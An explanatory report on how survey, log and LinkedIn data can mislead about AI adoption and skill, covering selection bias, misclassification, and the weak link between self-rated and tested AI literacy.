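# What self-reports and platform data can tell us about AI diffusion and capability

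## What do AI diffusion and AI skill mean, and how can data on them mislead?

AI diffusion is the spread of artificial intelligence (AI) through workplaces, schools and homes. Economists track it because AI can change wages, jobs and output only where people use it, and forecasters track it to judge when those changes will happen. Most of their figures are self-reports or platform data. A self-report is what a person or firm says about its own AI use, skill or gains, in a survey or on a profile such as a LinkedIn page. Platform data are records that an online service holds as a by-product of its business: profiles, chat logs, payments, or commits (saved changes to software code). Both are cheap and plentiful, but they can be badly wrong. Some of the problems are plain errors, but many arise because people use the word "use" for different quantities.

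### One worker, several quantities

Suppose an insurance company has bought ChatGPT licences for its staff. In January, one of its claims handlers has a licence but has never opened the program. In February she opens it once. By June she uses it every day. By December she uses it well, and knows which letters it drafts reliably and which clauses she has to check.

*AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay on why AI's economic effects may come slowly, defines adoption as the decision of a person, team or firm to use a technology, and diffusion as the wider social process that raises the level of adoption. By that definition, an unused licence does not count as adoption, but many datasets count it anyway. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of business customers by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dates an organisation's adoption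 from the week it takes out a paid workspace. The study keeps idle weeks in the data as zeros, which makes the gap between access and use visible. In 12 of the 521 company-years matched to US public companies, the company had a workspace but nobody sent a message.

The adoption rate is the share of people or firms that use AI at all in a stated period, and the handler enters it in February. She counts as a user if the question covers the past year, but probably not if it covers only the past two weeks, as in the US Census Bureau's business survey. The rate also depends on what counts as adopting. *From the firm- to the application-level* (Hoffreumon et al., 2026) reviews two studies of "adoption", one that counted firms using any of five technologies, including automated guided vehicles, and another that asked executives whether they had invested in AI.

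Adoption rates also depend on whether firms are weighted by employment, meaning that each firm in a survey counts in proportion to its number of workers. In the US, firms with 250 or more workers make up 0.9 percent of firms and employ 56 percent of workers, according to Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note. If those firms all used AI and no others did, the adoption rate would be 0.9 percent of firms, or 56 percent with employment weights. Neither number is the share of workers who use AI. The weighted figure includes everyone who works at an adopting firm, even those who never use AI. It also leaves out workers who use AI at firms that have not adopted it, a group that Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) identified in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*.

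Between February and June, the handler's contribution to the adoption rate stays the same, but her intensity of use changes. Intensity means how often, how long or for how much of their work adopters use AI. Adoption can be high while intensity is low. The Knight essay cites an estimate that 40 percent of US adults used generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. According to headlines at the time, generative AI was spreading faster than the personal computer, but a comparison based on hours of use might well show the reverse. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), from the St. Louis Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, tracks both the share of workers in an occupation who use AI and the share of people doing a given task who use AI for it. It describes adoption as widespread but shallow.

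Skill is harder to observe from outside. AI literacy is the knowledge and skill needed to understand, use and judge AI systems. Official definitions are looser. The European Commission's *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners* adds "future-ready attitudes", which have no right answers. The think tank interface points out in *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* that the European Union's AI Act requires organisations to ensure a "sufficient" level of AI literacy among their staff without specifying what is sufficient. AI literacy can be measured in two ways. Self-rated skill is a person's own rating of their AI literacy, and tested skill is their score on questions or tasks with answers that others can mark.

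Heavy use of AI is not a reliable measure of skill. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) compares customers on the same paid plan by their "reasoning tokens", the units of text that a model generates while working out an answer. Users at the 95th percentile consume seven times as many as the median user. OpenAI, which sells the product, treats this gap as a sign of how much value typical users are missing. The gap does show a real difference in intensity of use, but tokens measure how much work the model does, and someone who words a hard question badly and has to ask it five times also uses many tokens.

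The capability of an AI system is what it can do when someone uses it to the full, which is separate from both diffusion and skill. Developers usually measure it with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with scored answers. Capability can jump overnight with a new release while the handler's habits stay the same. She can also get much better results from an unchanged model in December than in June because she has become more skilled at using it.

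Uplift is how many times as much work a person or team gets done with AI as without it. Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do (theoretical exposure), that usage logs show it doing (observed exposure), or that workers say it can do (reported exposure).

### Where the figures come from

The evidence on all this comes in seven main kinds.

- Surveys ask people or firms about their own use, skill or gains.
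- Profiles carry the skills and job histories that people publish about themselves, often with an employer in mind.
- Logs are the records that a service makes automatically whenever someone uses it.
- Payments show who bought an AI service and for how much, but not whether anyone opened it.
- Tests set questions or tasks that others can mark.
- Experiments give AI to some people at random, withhold it from others, and compare their work.
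- Official records are the statistics and registers that governments keep, such as payrolls and output, and the Federal Reserve (2026) has proposed a set of public indicators of this type for following AI's economic effects.

*Slow data public health* distinguishes "designed" data, which researchers collect to answer a question, from "organic" data, which are a by-product of some other activity. Survey designers can at least document whom they asked and how. Nobody planned whom organic data such as logs and payment records would cover, so an analyst has to work out afterwards who is missing.

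### Why a larger sample cures only random error

A claims handler who used AI for four hours last week may report five, while a colleague who also used it for four hours may report three. This kind of random error differs from person to person and averages out in large samples. Systematic error shifts answers in one direction, and a larger sample doesn't remove it. If everyone rounds up, the average of a million answers is still too high.

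Selection means that the people, firms or tasks in the data differ from those left out, and it behaves like systematic error. Suppose that 30 percent of workers use AI and that users are twice as likely as non-users to answer a survey about it. Users then supply 60 of every 130 answers, or 46 percent. The usual margin of error is about 4 points either way with 500 answers and about 0.04 points with 5 million, but both surveys centre on 46 percent instead of 30 because a larger sample does not correct for selection.

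Statisticians call this the big data paradox, which *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) restates as "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." In polling before the 2016 US presidential election, the correlation between answering a poll and supporting Donald Trump was only about −0.005. According to *Six Statistical Senses* (2022), this made 2.3 million answers no more accurate than about 400 from a random sample in which everyone responded truthfully.

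Vaccination surveys are a rare case in which researchers could measure such errors, because governments had counted the doses. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) found that two very large surveys had smaller margins of error than a small one but were more biased. Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) made the same kind of comparison for India in *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*. A survey that recruited through Facebook and received 25,000 responses a week overestimated the share of adults with a first dose by 37 percentage points on average. A telephone survey with 2,700 responses a week overestimated it by 14 points. Even after weighting, 74 percent of the Facebook respondents had a college education, compared with 13 percent of Indian adults.

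Their method expresses the error as the product of three numbers: the correlation between having the trait and being in the data, a factor that grows with the share of the population missing from the data, and the spread of the trait. For the Facebook survey these averaged 0.0038, 213 and 0.45, which multiply to about 0.36. A correlation of 0.0038 is too small to notice, but it produces a large error here because almost all of India's population is missing from the data.

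Company logs have the same weakness, even though they can run to millions of messages. Chatterji and colleagues warn that a firm with no ChatGPT Enterprise account may be using a rival's product or reaching ChatGPT some other way. Collecting more messages from existing customers would not reveal that use.

### When users say no and non-users say yes

Even a perfect sample gives a wrong adoption rate if people answer wrongly. The size of the error follows from a formula that epidemiologists use for imperfect diagnostic tests, set out in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*:

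p = Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π)

Here p is the observed adoption rate and π is the true rate. Sensitivity, Se, is the share of users who say yes, and specificity, Sp, is the share of non-users who say no. The first product is the share of all respondents who are users and say yes, and the second is the share who are non-users but say yes.

Suppose a survey has a sensitivity (Se) of 0.90 and a specificity (Sp) of 0.95, so 90 percent of AI users and 5 percent of non-users report using AI. If 10 percent of workers use AI, the survey finds 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90, or 13.5 percent. If 50 percent do, it finds 47.5 percent. With these error rates, the survey overstates AI use when the true share (π) is below one third, because there are so many non-users who might falsely report use, and understates it when π is above one third. The survey also understates growth. The measured change is the true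 change in π multiplied by Se + Sp − 1, here 0.85, so a rise from 10 to 50 percent appears as 34 points instead of 40, and as a 3.5-fold increase instead of a fivefold one.

If Se and Sp are known, the formula can be solved for π: π = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1). *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies this correction to a rapid HIV test that was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3 percent. The corrected estimate is 2.4 percent, but its standard error is larger than that, at 3.7 percentage points. The correction depends on how well the validation study measures Se and Sp, and here most of the standard error comes from a specificity estimate based on only 32 uninfected people.

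Such studies are hard to do well for AI use. *AI Tools Adoption across the Double Diamond Workflow* (2026) surveyed 443 designers, asking first whether they used AI and then whether they used it in each of four phases of their work. Of the 90 who confirmed no use in any phase, six had said yes to the general question. If the detailed answers are correct, the general question had a specificity of about 93 percent. But the detailed answers are also self-reports, and some of the six may have used AI for something outside the four phases.

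Usage logs can contain errors too. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) used the automatic records of two coding tools to date when developers at one company started using AI. The company also labelled code changes that AI had written. Of the 451 developers with tool records, 87 had a labelled change before their first recorded month of tool use.

### Why noisy measures hide real links

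Researchers often want a relationship instead of a rate: whether people who rate their AI skill highly also score well on tests, say. Random error does not cancel out here. It shrinks the correlation (r, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship):

r observed = r true × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

Here, x and y are the two measures, "r true" is the correlation that error-free measures would show, and "r observed" is the correlation in the data. *The reliability paradox* (Hedge, Powell and Sumner, 2017) defines reliability as the extent to which a measure consistently ranks individuals, where 1 means no measurement error. In the paper's example, the true correlation is 0.5. If both measures have a reliability of 0.8, researchers should expect to see a correlation of 0.4. If both have a reliability of 0.6, they should expect 0.3, and they need 84 people to detect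 the link instead of the 29 they would need with error-free measures.

A larger sample makes that 0.3 more precise but does not bring it back to 0.5. Large samples average out random error when estimating a mean, but they do not remove its effect on a correlation. This matters a great deal for studies that compare self-rated with tested skill. Reliability also drops when the people in a study are more alike, even if the measurement error stays the same. A questionnaire that distinguishes skill levels fairly well in the general public may barely do so within a team of software engineers.

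In principle, dividing the observed correlation by the square root reverses the shrinkage. In a simulation with a true correlation of 0.80, *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize* got corrected values from 0.38 to 1.72, though a correlation cannot exceed 1. The formula also assumes that the errors in x and y are unrelated. This is doubtful when one person supplies both answers, because an optimist may overstate both her skill and the time that AI saves her, which can make the observed correlation too high.

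### Level, ranking and change

How much these problems matter depends on whether a figure is used to estimate a level (the size of a quantity), a ranking (the order of people or groups), or a change over time. A measure can get some of these right and others wrong, so each needs its own check.

If AI use rises in a year from 20 to 30 percent among nurses and from 40 to 55 percent among lawyers, and a survey adds 10 points to every figure, all the levels are wrong, but lawyers still rank above nurses and the rises of 10 and 15 points are correct. Percentage growth is understated, since nurses' use grew by half but appears to have grown by a third. Conversely, if half of a class overrate their skill and half underrate it, the average self-rating can match the average test score even though the self-ratings put the students in the wrong order.

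In *Big data, big problems* (2021), the people who ran one of the big American vaccination surveys defended it by arguing that no single number shows whether a survey suits every purpose, and that tracking trends differs from estimating a level. Yang and colleagues later found that the survey's weekly vaccination rate was typically 13 percentage points too high, but its week-to-week change was off by only 0.7 points. The survey also correctly showed a higher vaccination rate among women than men, although it put the gap at 5 points instead of the true 7.

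This is encouraging up to a point, but a weekly error of 0.7 points is not trivial when the true rate was rising by only three or four points a week, and the errors accumulated. Over about fourteen weeks, the survey showed a rise of 56 points while the official count showed 46, so the survey's error grew from 5 points to about 15.

Researchers should therefore check whether the error is constant rather than assume it, and with AI there are specific reasons to doubt it. Allen suggests that the social pressure on answers has probably changed direction. Soon after generative AI became popular, employees and firms may have played down their use because companies were worried about security. More recently, executives may feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency. A survey conducted during this shift would show growth even if nobody had changed how they worked.

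## Do people who rate their AI skills highly score well on tests?

People who rate their AI skills highly score well on tests only slightly more often than chance would predict. When researchers gave the same people a self-rating questionnaire and a marked test of AI literacy, the two scores were only weakly correlated (0.04 to 0.24). Most measurement of AI skill relies on self-ratings, and the skills that people list on LinkedIn are self-ratings too. Tomáš Lintner's systematic review covered 16 AI literacy scales published by mid-2024, and 13 of them used self-report (described in Verí, 2026, *Beyond AI Literacy*).

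### What the questionnaires and the tests ask

The Meta AI Literacy Scale (MAILS) is a typical self-rating questionnaire with 34 statements, such as "I can operate AI applications" and "I know definitions of artificial intelligence". People rate themselves on each from 0 (hardly any ability) to 10 (almost perfect ability). In *MAILS*, Carolus, Koch and colleagues (2023) tested a longer list of statements on 300 German speakers in early November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT came out. Almost a fifth of the group said they had never used AI. In a factor analysis, answers to related statements rose and fell together as the theory predicted. This is evidence that people answer consistently, but it doesn't show whether their answers are true.

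MAILS uses self-ratings because, in the psychological theory behind it, people's belief in their own ability influences whether they intend to use a technology and whether they go on to use it. Confidence may therefore be the right thing to measure when predicting who will take up AI, but treating the score as a measure of skill causes problems.

Test questions look quite different. One item in the Generative AI Literacy Assessment Test (GLAT) describes an AI tool's summary of a research paper about screen time and attention spans in children, and asks what to do next. The correct answer is to check the paper itself, rather than accept the summary, ask the tool for more detail, or get a second AI summary. Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2024, *GLAT*) wrote 25 such questions and gave them to 200 students. They dropped five that did not separate strong students from weak ones well,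 and gave 355 more students the remaining 20. The 20-question test had a reliability of 0.80 and was most precise for students somewhat below average.

The AI Competency Objective Scale (AICOS) is a multiple-choice test for adults in general. In *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy*, Markus, Carolus and Wienrich (2025) started with 282 questions, most of them from earlier tests and online courses, and ended up with 51. These range from "What is a 'prompt'?" to short case studies. The test's reliability was 0.83 among 514 German speakers aged 18 to 74. AICOS scores correlated 0.58 with a dozen questions from two older tests and 0.42 with a five-question follow-up quiz, and people with a computer science background scored higher. These checks provide limited support for the test because the dozen older questions came from the same pool as the AICOS questions, and the quiz drew on computer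 science exams, so it rewarded technical knowledge more than the ability to work well with AI.

A fourth instrument, SAIL4ALL, has 56 items on four themes and suits the general population, according to *Beyond Tool Adoption* (2026). Verí notes that its structure is a reason not to add the theme scores into a single total, which makes it awkward to use for ranking people.

### When the same people take both

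For *Meta AI literacy scale* (2024), Koch, Carolus and colleagues gave 120 people in Germany the MAILS self-rating questionnaire and a 30-question knowledge test in November 2023. Self-rated AI literacy had a correlation of 0.21 with test scores. Because the sample was small, the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from about 0.03 to 0.38. Self-ratings of knowledge alone had a slightly higher correlation, at 0.25. Oddly, the strongest correlation, 0.41, was for people's ratings of three statements about managing their emotions while using AI.

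Self-rated literacy correlated much more strongly (0.49) with how often people said they used AI. In a separate group of 149 English speakers, it correlated 0.55 with a positive attitude to AI, and between 0.42 and 0.93 with the parts of three other self-rating questionnaires. Some of that agreement is probably due to people being optimistic in all their answers. Even so, MAILS seems to measure familiarity with AI and enthusiasm for it far better than it measures knowledge.

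Markus and colleagues gave a ten-statement version of MAILS, a self-rating questionnaire, to the 514 people who took the AICOS test, and found a correlation of 0.04 between the two scores. A weak test doesn't explain the low correlation, because the same people's AICOS scores correlated 0.58 with their scores on other test questions. AICOS was measuring something stable that the self-ratings did not capture.

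The two teams share members but made opposite predictions. Koch and colleagues predicted that answers on a valid questionnaire would correlate highly with AI knowledge, and they counted a correlation of 0.21 as confirmation. Markus and colleagues predicted a correlation of no more than 0.20, reasoning that self-rated and tested knowledge are different things, and they counted 0.04 as confirmation. Almost any result could have been counted as confirming one of these predictions, so the correlations are more informative than the teams' conclusions about them.

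In 2026 the AICOS team published a 12-question short form of its AI skills test, with norms from 2,131 German-speaking adults. Verí reports a correlation of 0.05 between scores on this short form and self-ratings on the short MAILS.

Perhaps MAILS and these tests measure different things. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, addressed this possibility by basing a self-rating questionnaire and a test on the same framework and giving both to 288 serving and trainee teachers in Taiwan. A typical self-rating item was "I am skilled in using AI applications to help me complete daily tasks." In a typical test item, teachers chose which of four classroom tasks called for a high "temperature", the setting that makes a chatbot's answers more varied. The correct answer was brainstorming new character designs for a game. The 12 correlations between the four self-rated areas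 and the three tested ones ranged from 0.07 to 0.24. The highest was between self-rated and tested understanding of concepts. The correlation between self-rated use and tested practical and ethical use was 0.10.

*Incoming Engineering Students' GenAI Literacy* (Das, Thompson and Bego, 2026) surveyed 212 first-year students at the University of Louisville in autumn 2025, using 11 GLAT questions and 10 self-rating statements from another questionnaire. The correlation between self-ratings and test scores was 0.07. Students who had used generative AI deliberately more than a few times rated themselves higher than the rest (0.68 against 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1) but got fewer questions right (55 percent against 60).

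That reversal amounts to about half a question out of 11, on a test with a reliability of only 0.53. One question may also penalise people for knowing current tools. The answer marked correct is that generative AI is unlikely to summarise the latest financial market trends accurately, because a model's knowledge stops at a cutoff date. By autumn 2025 popular chatbots could search the web, so regular users had good reason to disagree, which could account for part of the gap. The safer reading is that experience raised confidence without visibly improving test scores.

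### What a correlation of 0.055 means

Verí pooled the three correlations between total scores, from Koch and colleagues and the two AICOS studies, and got 0.055, with a 95 percent interval from −0.047 to 0.156. The interval is wide for a combined 2,765 people because the method allows for variation between studies, and three studies are too few to estimate that variation precisely.

The estimate has two weaknesses, both of which Verí points out. All three studies come from one research programme and use versions of MAILS, so they cannot show how other questionnaires would perform. The short-form study, which carries 77 percent of the weight, also reports figures that don't match. A correlation of 0.05 among 2,131 people should have a p-value of about 0.02, but the article gives 0.11. That p-value would fit a group of roughly 1,000, so perhaps only some of the respondents supplied both scores,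 though the article doesn't make this clear. If only some did, weighting the studies by size would give a correlation of about 0.06, almost the same as before. Dropping the short-form study gives 0.107, but with only two studies left, the interval runs from −0.747 to 0.828, which is too wide to be useful.

The other two comparisons help with the first weakness because Zhang and colleagues and Das and colleagues also found weak links, using other questionnaires in other countries. When Verí added an average of the 12 Taiwanese correlations, the pooled correlation rose to 0.079. The pool did not include the Louisville result of 0.07, which would barely change that figure.

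To see what such numbers mean in practice, take someone who is in the top half of a group by self-rating. If both scores follow normal distributions, the chance that this person is also in the top half on the test is

P = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

where r is the correlation and the arcsine is in radians. With r = 0, the chance is 50 percent. With r = 0.055, it is 52 percent.

| Comparison | People | r | Chance of being in the top half on the test |
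|---|---|---|---|
| Koch and colleagues | 120 | 0.21 | 57% |
| Markus and colleagues, full AICOS | 514 | 0.04 | 51% |
| Short AICOS, as given by Verí | 2,131 | 0.05 | 52% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 288 | 0.07 to 0.24 | 52% to 58% |
| Das and colleagues | 212 | 0.07 | 52% |
| Pooled estimate by Verí | 2,765 | 0.055 | 52% |

Suppose an employer wants the more AI-literate half of 100 staff and picks the 50 who rate themselves highest. About 26 of those 50 will be in the top half on the test, compared with 25 if the employer picked at random. At the upper end of Verí's interval, it would be between 27 and 28.

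People usually judge their own abilities more accurately than this. *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (Zell and Krizan, 2014) combined 22 meta-analyses covering many kinds of ability and found an average correlation of 0.29 between self-ratings and performance. That corresponds to a 59 percent chance, or about 30 of the employer's 50. One possible reason for the difference is feedback. Students get grades and athletes get results, but someone who uses a chatbot badly may never find out.

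Correcting for measurement error, as in the previous section, barely strengthens the link between self-ratings and test scores. With reliabilities of 0.83 for AICOS and 0.77 for the short MAILS, the correlation rises from 0.055 to 0.07. Using the short AICOS's reliability of 0.71 instead also gives 0.07. For the true correlation to be as high as 0.29, both instruments would need reliabilities of about 0.19, and nobody has reported reliabilities close to that low. The reported reliabilities measure how consistent a person's answers are within one sitting and may overstate how stable scores are from week to week, but the overstatement would have to be very large for the correction to make much difference.

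### Could the tests be at fault?

A person may use AI very well without being able to define a token. Most of the tests consist of multiple-choice questions about knowledge, and Markus and colleagues acknowledge that AICOS measures only knowledge, which is often a poor guide to behaviour. Zhang and colleagues criticise some GLAT questions for testing knowledge of jargon rather than ability to use the tools.

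If this were the whole explanation, self-ratings of knowledge should match scores on knowledge tests, but the two are only weakly correlated. The correlation was 0.25 in the German study, and the closest equivalent among the Taiwanese teachers was 0.24. Das and colleagues found a correlation of 0.07, even after leaving out the GLAT questions they thought too technical for new students.

It would be even better to measure how well people work with AI, which Jin and colleagues tried with 83 students from medicine, nursing and other health fields. The students first took GLAT and a short chart-reading test, and filled in a self-rating questionnaire about ChatGPT. They then studied charts of how nurses had worked in a simulated ward, wrote a 100-word answer and took six multiple-choice questions. They did this first alone, then with new data and a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers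 used a regression to test which of the earlier scores predicted performance with the chatbot, holding the others constant.

Self-rated skill may not predict how well someone works with AI, while scores on GLAT, a knowledge test, predict it modestly. Students who scored one standard deviation higher on GLAT did 0.22 standard deviations better on the AI-assisted task. The figure for self-rated ChatGPT skill was −0.16, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Chart-reading skill was a better predictor than GLAT, at 0.32. The evidence is thin because it comes from one task and 83 people, and the GLAT result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.04).

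Narrow samples are another worry. The participants were mostly German speakers from a paid online panel, students, or teachers. The Louisville engineers were similar to one another, which probably lowered their correlation. But the 514 people who took AICOS ranged from nurses and shop workers to data scientists, and they had the lowest correlation even though their scores varied widely. Nobody yet knows whether the result holds in, for example, a company where staff have used AI daily for years and get regular feedback on their work.

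The tests also leave out the skills needed to supervise AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by using software tools. Supervising agents is a growing part of the job, but it wasn't relevant when earlier tests were written. The supervisor has to decide how much access the agent needs, notice when new evidence shows that its plan is wrong, return to a working version after a mistake, and check that the agent did what it reported. Among the 24 empirical publications in the review, Verí found no validated test of individuals that covered all of these skills, though some covered parts. The search was selective, so such a test may exist elsewhere. Until one is found, we can't tell whether people who call themselves good at managing agents are right.

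Some self-reports can still be useful. Verí describes a 13-item questionnaire by Lau and colleagues about critical thinking when using AI, including whether people verify the AI's output. People with higher scores judged claims more accurately in a fact-checking task with a GPT-based tool. Asking people what they do may work better than asking how good they are, although it relies on them reporting their behaviour accurately.

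### Do people overestimate their AI skills?

A low correlation between self-ratings and test scores means that people who rate themselves higher don't reliably score higher. Neither a low nor a high correlation shows whether people rate themselves too highly on average. If five workers each predicted two marks more than they went on to score, the correlation would be perfect and all five would be overconfident.

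To measure overestimation, researchers need self-ratings and test scores in the same unit, such as predicted and actual marks. None of the comparisons above has this. Das and colleagues point out that the students' average self-rating, 0.64, was higher than their average test score, 0.58. But 0.64 is a rescaled level of agreement with statements like "I can use generative AI tools to improve my work efficiency", and students who agree fairly strongly with that aren't predicting that they will get 64 percent of GLAT questions right. The gap also depends on the test's difficulty, since the same students would have scored above 0.64 on a sufficiently easy test.

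Zhang and colleagues sorted their teachers into six groups, including 43 who seemed to overestimate themselves and 59 who seemed to underestimate themselves. They first standardised every score, which set the average self-rating and the average test score to the same value. The groups therefore show who rated themselves high or low compared with other teachers, but cannot show whether teachers in general are overconfident.

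Both teams mention the Dunning–Kruger effect, the idea that people with little skill overrate themselves because they lack the knowledge to see their mistakes, but their data can't establish it. If self-ratings were pure noise, the weakest and strongest quarters on the test would both rate themselves about average. The weakest would then look overconfident and the strongest modest, even though lack of skill hadn't distorted anyone's judgement. Experiments in which people do a task with AI and then estimate their own score are a better source.

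Companies that sell skills assessments have much larger samples. Workera's benchmark, for example, covers 88,753 employees. But these companies benefit from finding a wide gap between confidence and skill, because it gives customers a reason to buy their product. Their data also suffer from selection bias, since they come from organisations that chose to assess their staff. Their figures would deserve more weight if they published the questions, the tests' reliability and how they chose participants, so that others could check whether low scores reflect poor skill or a hard test.

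There is even less evidence on change over time. Koch and colleagues wrote that scores on a valid questionnaire should rise after training, but they had no data to test this. None of the comparisons gave the same people both a self-rating questionnaire and a test before and after a course, or a year apart. If self-ratings mostly reflect familiarity with AI, they will rise as AI spreads even if people get no better at using it.

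## What can LinkedIn profiles show about AI skills?

LinkedIn profiles show fairly well which countries, cities and occupations have the most people working in AI, but they are a poor guide to how many people have AI skills or how fast that number is growing. People rate their own skills on LinkedIn, and they can only list a skill or leave it out. Statisticians use the profiles anyway because official statistics rarely record AI skills and LinkedIn has more than a billion registered users.

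### From a typed skill to a national figure

When someone adds a skill such as "deep learning" to their LinkedIn profile, LinkedIn matches it to one of about 41,000 standardised skills. *LinkedIn data*, a note on method from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), explains that LinkedIn has divided AI skills into two groups since 2023. "AI engineering" includes machine learning, deep learning and computer vision. "AI literacy" consists of prompt engineering, generative art and products such as ChatGPT, Midjourney and GitHub Copilot. People can get into the "AI literacy" group by typing a product's name, so it measures something different from the AI literacy tests in the previous section.

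LinkedIn standardises job titles too, sorting them into about 15,000 occupations and then merging these into about 3,600 broader jobs regardless of seniority. An "AI job" is one that requires AI skills, such as machine learning engineer or data scientist. LinkedIn identifies these jobs partly by how common AI skills are among the people who hold them. "AI talent" means members who hold an AI job. The analyst in Lyon doesn't count as AI talent just because she lists deep learning, although the OECD's migration figures seem to use a wider definition that would include her.

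Two measures follow from these definitions:

AI talent concentration = members in AI jobs / all LinkedIn members in the country

AI skill penetration = AI skills among an occupation's 50 most characteristic skills / 50

LinkedIn finds the 50 most characteristic skills of an occupation by multiplying how often each skill appears in that occupation by a factor that shrinks towards zero as the skill becomes common across all occupations. Microsoft Word scores low because people in every occupation list it. If four of the top 50 skills for engineers are AI skills, AI skill penetration among engineers is 4/50, or 8 percent.

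The 8 percent is the share of listed skills that are AI skills, not the share of engineers who have them. It would be the same whether a tenth or half of engineers listed those four skills. The measure can also fall as AI spreads. If people in every occupation listed ChatGPT, its score would drop towards zero, as Word's does, and it would leave the top 50.

For comparisons between countries, the OECD uses relative penetration:

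Relative penetration = sum of the country's penetration rates / sum of the global average rates for the same occupations

If penetration is 8 percent among a country's engineers and 4 percent among its analysts, and the global average is 4 percent for both, the country scores 12/8, or 1.5. The score only compares countries, so if penetration doubled everywhere, every score would stay the same. It also covers only the occupations that a country shares with the global list. In the OECD's example, if only two occupations in Peru have AI skills, the global average uses only those two, so a country with a tiny AI sector can still score well.

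The OECD's relative AI hiring index has a similar limitation, since it can be high even when AI hiring is falling. It divides growth in AI hiring by growth in all hiring, so a score of 1.2 means that AI hiring outpaced overall hiring by 20 percent. If AI hiring fell by 4 percent and all hiring fell by 20 percent, the score would still be 0.96/0.80, or 1.2.

The OECD publishes these figures on its AI policy website, OECD.AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a widely cited annual survey of the field, covers AI skill penetration in its education chapter and AI hiring and talent concentration in its economy chapter. CBRE, a commercial property company, uses LinkedIn data to tell employers which cities have the most AI workers.

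### Who has a profile, and who lists skills

The OECD normally includes only countries where LinkedIn covers at least 40 percent of the labour force. It makes an exception for India because of the country's economic importance, but warns that the Indian figures may be less complete. The Development Data Partnership's *The Digitalization Transition in Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Peru* cautions that LinkedIn data for those countries may lean towards formal, knowledge-intensive work.

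Dorn, Schoner and colleagues (2024), in *Multidimensional Skills as a Measure of Human Capital*, compared LinkedIn users with the US population. They used public profiles that Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, had copied from LinkedIn in 2019. Their final sample was 8.75 million college graduates, or 13.5 percent of all working US graduates aged 23 to 64. People in the sample were younger than graduates in a large Census Bureau survey (37.5 years old on average against 41.9), more often male (54 percent against 48) and more likely to have a graduate degree (39 percent against 29). The sample had too many people in management, finance, IT and media, and too few in education and health care.

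Whether a field of study appears overrepresented or underrepresented in profiles depends on what they are compared with. Dorn and colleagues found that graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics were overrepresented. But *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) compared Revelio's profiles with a government survey of graduates, by graduation year, and found too few engineering majors.

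Uneven coverage distorts AI talent concentration in a predictable way:

Measured concentration = true concentration × (share of AI workers with a profile / share of all workers with a profile)

A country's measured concentration of AI workers, meaning their share of LinkedIn profiles, depends partly on how many other workers have profiles. Suppose that in each of two countries, 1 percent of workers hold AI jobs and 90 percent of those AI workers are on LinkedIn. If 45 percent of all workers have a profile in the first country and 75 percent do in the second, measured concentration is 2 percent in the first and 1.2 percent in the second, although the actual share is the same. Measured concentration in the first country would also fall if more of its nurses and teachers joined LinkedIn. The OECD warns that coverage may affect this measure and advises caution in using it.

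After Dorn and colleagues removed LinkedIn profiles with missing or inconsistent information, only 49 percent of the rest listed at least one skill in English. Those profiles listed 19.9 skills on average, but a tenth listed seven or fewer and a tenth listed 37 or more. A missing AI skill may therefore mean that someone cannot use AI, or only that their profile is incomplete or out of date.

### Why the count can rise when skills do not

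Revelio Labs notes that people can be slow to update their profiles after changing jobs, especially after a layoff. Listed skills probably become outdated in a different way, because a skill stays on a profile until the user deletes it, and few people have a reason to do so. The number of people listing a skill therefore tends to rise, even if some of them have forgotten how to use it.

People also have good reason to add fashionable skills. For *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026), Stephany, Teutloff and Leone showed 1,725 recruiters in the UK, the US and Germany pairs of invented CVs and asked whom they would invite to an interview. Listing AI skills raised a candidate's chance of an invitation by about 8 to 15 percentage points. Certificates from universities or technology companies generally helped little more than listing the skills alone. The main exception was office assistants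 without a degree, for whom a university certificate helped a lot. The experiment used CVs, but Dorn and colleagues cite a LinkedIn figure that 48 percent of recruiters on the platform use members' skill data to fill vacancies. Listing an AI skill is free, and most recruiters will not ask for proof before they offer an interview.

LinkedIn also influences which skills people list by suggesting terms that other members often use as they type. This makes profiles easier to compare, but a new suggestion could prompt thousands of people to list a skill they have had for years. The OECD's penetration measure uses only skills that members added themselves, which should exclude any that LinkedIn infers from the rest of a profile. It still includes skills that people added because LinkedIn suggested them.

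The number of people with AI skills on LinkedIn also depends on which skills count as AI skills. LinkedIn's *Future of Work Report* (2023) counted 121 of 38,000 skills as AI skills, and its growth index covered members who listed at least two of them. The "AI literacy" group in the OECD's note includes GPT-3 and Google Bard, a name that Google has since dropped. LinkedIn has to update such a list to keep it useful, but each update can change the count even if nobody edits a profile. Counts of AI job adverts have the same problem. Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings* (2026) explains that Lightcast, a labour-market data company, revises its list of AI skills every year.

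The choice of definition can affect an estimate more than all the other errors. In *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (2026), Rathinam and Kinoshita estimated that 519,000 people in the US develop AI systems. Their research centre's earlier definition, which counted whole occupations, would put the figure at nearly 28 million, 54 times as many. Each definition is defensible for a different question, but headlines about "the AI workforce" rarely make clear which one was used.

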